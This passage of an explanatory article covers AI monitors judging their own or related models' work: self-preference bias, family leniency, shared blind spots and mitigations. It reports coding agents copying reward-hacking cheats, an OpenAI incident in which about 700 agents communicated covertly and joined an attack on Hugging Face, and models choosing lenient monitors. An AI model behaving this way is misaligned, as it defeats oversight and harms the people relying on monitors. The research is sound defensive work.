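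Tests on fixed examples can easily miss the bias, because the examples usually come from people or other models. A developer who tested the same-turn format with Claude Sonnet 4 on GPT-5's patches would measure an AUROC of 0.99 and might not expect GPT-5 to score 0.89 on its own patches. In a test with ready-made essays, seven of the ten models were on average harsher on essays that appeared as their own. Fixed examples do sometimes reveal the bias, since some models rated ready-made computer-use actions as less risky when the actions appeared in their own turn.

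Developers can largely avoid the problem by moving the action to a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier work. The size of the bias in practice is unclear, because the tasks were short and simple, and only the correctness dataset had an objective measure of whether the ratings were right.

A model that approves its own harmful action may look as if it is colluding. But Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. They argue that a failure that looks like collusion may therefore not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that showing a model isn't scheming doesn't rule out such failures. The results in new conversations fit this view. A model that wanted to protect its own actions would have reason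 to do so there too, yet GPT-5 rated its failing patches accurately. (A scheming model that didn't recognize its patches in a new conversation would do the same, so this is only modest evidence.)

### Company tests of leniency toward a model's own family

Anthropic often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic notes the risk that a reviewer could collude, "intentionally or accidentally", with a model it recognizes as Claude.

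To test for this, the company had a weaker model act as an agent in made-up situations. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. Claude models then rated how safe the agent's behavior was. The models were told in some cases that Claude had produced the transcript and in others that another company's model had, and the bias was the difference between the ratings in the two cases.

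Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favored transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored them by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and Sonnet 4.6 was between Haiku and the Opus models. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favored them by less than 0.1 points, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

This is reassuring about labels but provides little evidence about recognition. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that wasn't among the reviewers, so no reviewer could recognize its own work. A model can also ignore labels and still be biased, as Khullar and colleagues found. Labels affected the judges more in Chae and colleagues' study of story ideas, perhaps because judging story ideas is more a matter of taste than judging whether an agent misled someone.

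*The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents in tools that developers use, Claude Code and Codex respectively. As code reviewers, neither rated its own company's code more favorably.

Even an impartial reviewer may be a poor check on a model from its own family. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators in that card came largely from the same model family. Their agreement that a model behaved well may only reflect shared assumptions.

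### Shared blind spots

Reviewers from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. Their measure builds on a simpler one called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions by chance and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models are always right and wrong together. The version the researchers used, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend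 to give and how confident they are.

In one study, nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, deciding without an answer key whether each answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

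All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The higher scores were partly deserved, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge can show this bias without recognizing anyone's style, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

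Goel and colleagues tested how error overlap changes with ability by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even though κ corrects for the agreement that comes from being right more often. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

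Overlapping errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses are actions that all three miss, and that the rest are independent. All three then miss those shared 5%, plus about 0.01% by coincidence. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, about 50 get past all three monitors instead of one. A fourth monitor with the same blind spots would catch almost none of the 50. The κ between any two of these monitors is about 0.47, so models don't need to be near-copies for the problem to be serious.

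The study doesn't show how much real monitors' errors overlap. It tested models available by early 2025 on exam questions, and models that get the same questions wrong may not miss the same harmful actions. The link between similar errors and generous judging is also only a correlation. But the study gives good reason to doubt that monitors from two companies will fail independently.

### Cooperation without recognizing a style

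Agents can also fail together when style plays no obvious part. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments on cheating among coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade them to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna.

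When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the rate fell from 96% to 68%. The code was identical in both cases, so its style can't explain the difference.

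Agents also did not favor work presented as their own. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it was presented as a teammate's, and in 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Style may still have mattered, because agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The agents may have preferred code that resembled their own, or the experimenters' cheats may have been less convincing for some other reason.

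Vaid also had GPT-5.6-luna review code written by copies of itself. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which suggests that copies are not lenient with each other by default. The cheating still spread because the code stayed visible in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 cheated too, although nearly all of them saw it labeled as rejected.

Agents that cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted are closer to imitating than colluding, because the accepted cheat shows them a method that works and suggests that the rules aren't enforced. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

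In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated deliberately. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible, in environments that were meant to be separate. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

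The agents found each other through openly readable messages, which they signed with names they had made up. Those in the attack ran on two different models, about 95% on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared an aim because many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scoring system. Many also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to do so. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have contributed.

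These agents met more of the economists' conditions than a monitor reading a single transcript does. They dealt with each other for days, could see what others had posted, and stood to gain from each other's discoveries. None of them reported another agent, and the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting people. In their reasoning, some of these agents treated reporting as outside their task or saw no easy way to do it. A monitor has been told to report problems, so it may well behave differently.

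The investigation itself shows how hard it can be to find an independent reviewer. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have. They didn't check whether Sol treated transcripts from unrelated models the same way, so its lack of skepticism could be favoritism toward related agents or a general tendency to believe what it reads.

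Agents may also seek out lenient monitors, whether or not those monitors are copies of themselves. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose which monitor to report their own misbehavior to, and they tended to choose the one they expected to be more lenient. They often chose an AI monitor over a human one. But when the human monitors came in tiers of different strictness, gpt-oss-120b made most of its reports to the junior tier instead of the AI. That model, at least, seems to have chosen monitors for their leniency and not because they were AIs.

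### Using other model families

A monitor from a different model family can't recognize the agent as a copy of itself, and it has less reason to expect favors in return. It should also avoid most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which was strongest when a model rated its own work. It may help less with blind spots, because Goel and colleagues found that these overlap across developers.

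A second monitor from a different model family can be worth using even if it is weaker. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the second comes from the same family, also misses 10%, and half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness while the rest are independent, the pair misses about 5.3%. If the second comes from another family and misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the first's, the pair misses only 2%. This advantage shrinks as the overlap grows. If the weaker monitor missed half of what the first one missed, the pair would miss 5%, nearly as much as the same-family pair.

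Using several independent monitors also produces more false alarms. If three monitors each flag 1% of harmless actions independently, and one flag is enough to stop an action, together they stop about 3% of harmless actions, and someone has to review each one. Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

Other drawbacks are practical. A company that develops its own models might have to send confidential code and transcripts to a competitor, or use an open-weights model that may be less capable. It is also hard to know how different two model families are. If Kimi K3 resembles Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's output, the two may share some blind spots. Different models can also cooperate, as two did readily in the OpenAI incident once they had a common aim and a way to communicate.

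### Hiding who acted

A developer can hide authorship by removing the agent's name, by putting its action in the user's turn of a new conversation, or by rewording what it wrote. Removing the name takes almost no effort, but it may not achieve much with the recent Claude models that Anthropic tested, because labels barely affected them. Removing the name also takes away information that an honest monitor could use. For example, if a model is known to falsely claim that it ran tests, a monitor given the model's name can check for this.

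Putting the action in a new conversation has the best evidence and requires only extra computation. But it doesn't change the text's style, so a monitor that can identify a laboratory from its models' prose could still do so.

Rewording would remove some of that style, but it has greater drawbacks. Even swapping in synonyms made one judge in the self-preference experiments less accurate, though it helped most of them. Small details can matter more for a monitor. For example, a paraphrase that describes a command as "cleaning up old files" could hide that the command deleted a backup. The developer would also have to trust the model that does the rewording.

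A model may miss its own harmful actions because it favors its own work or because it has the same blind spots when acting and reviewing. Hiding authorship doesn't fix blind spots, so developers need to know which problem they have. They could collect harmful actions by two models, A and B, and have each model review all of them in new conversations. Suppose each model misses 20% of its own harmful actions and 10% of the other's. Either problem could cause this gap. Developers could then reword A's actions without changing what they do. If A's misses fall to 10%, A was probably reacting to the style. If A still misses the same actions, it probably doesn't understand why they are harmful.
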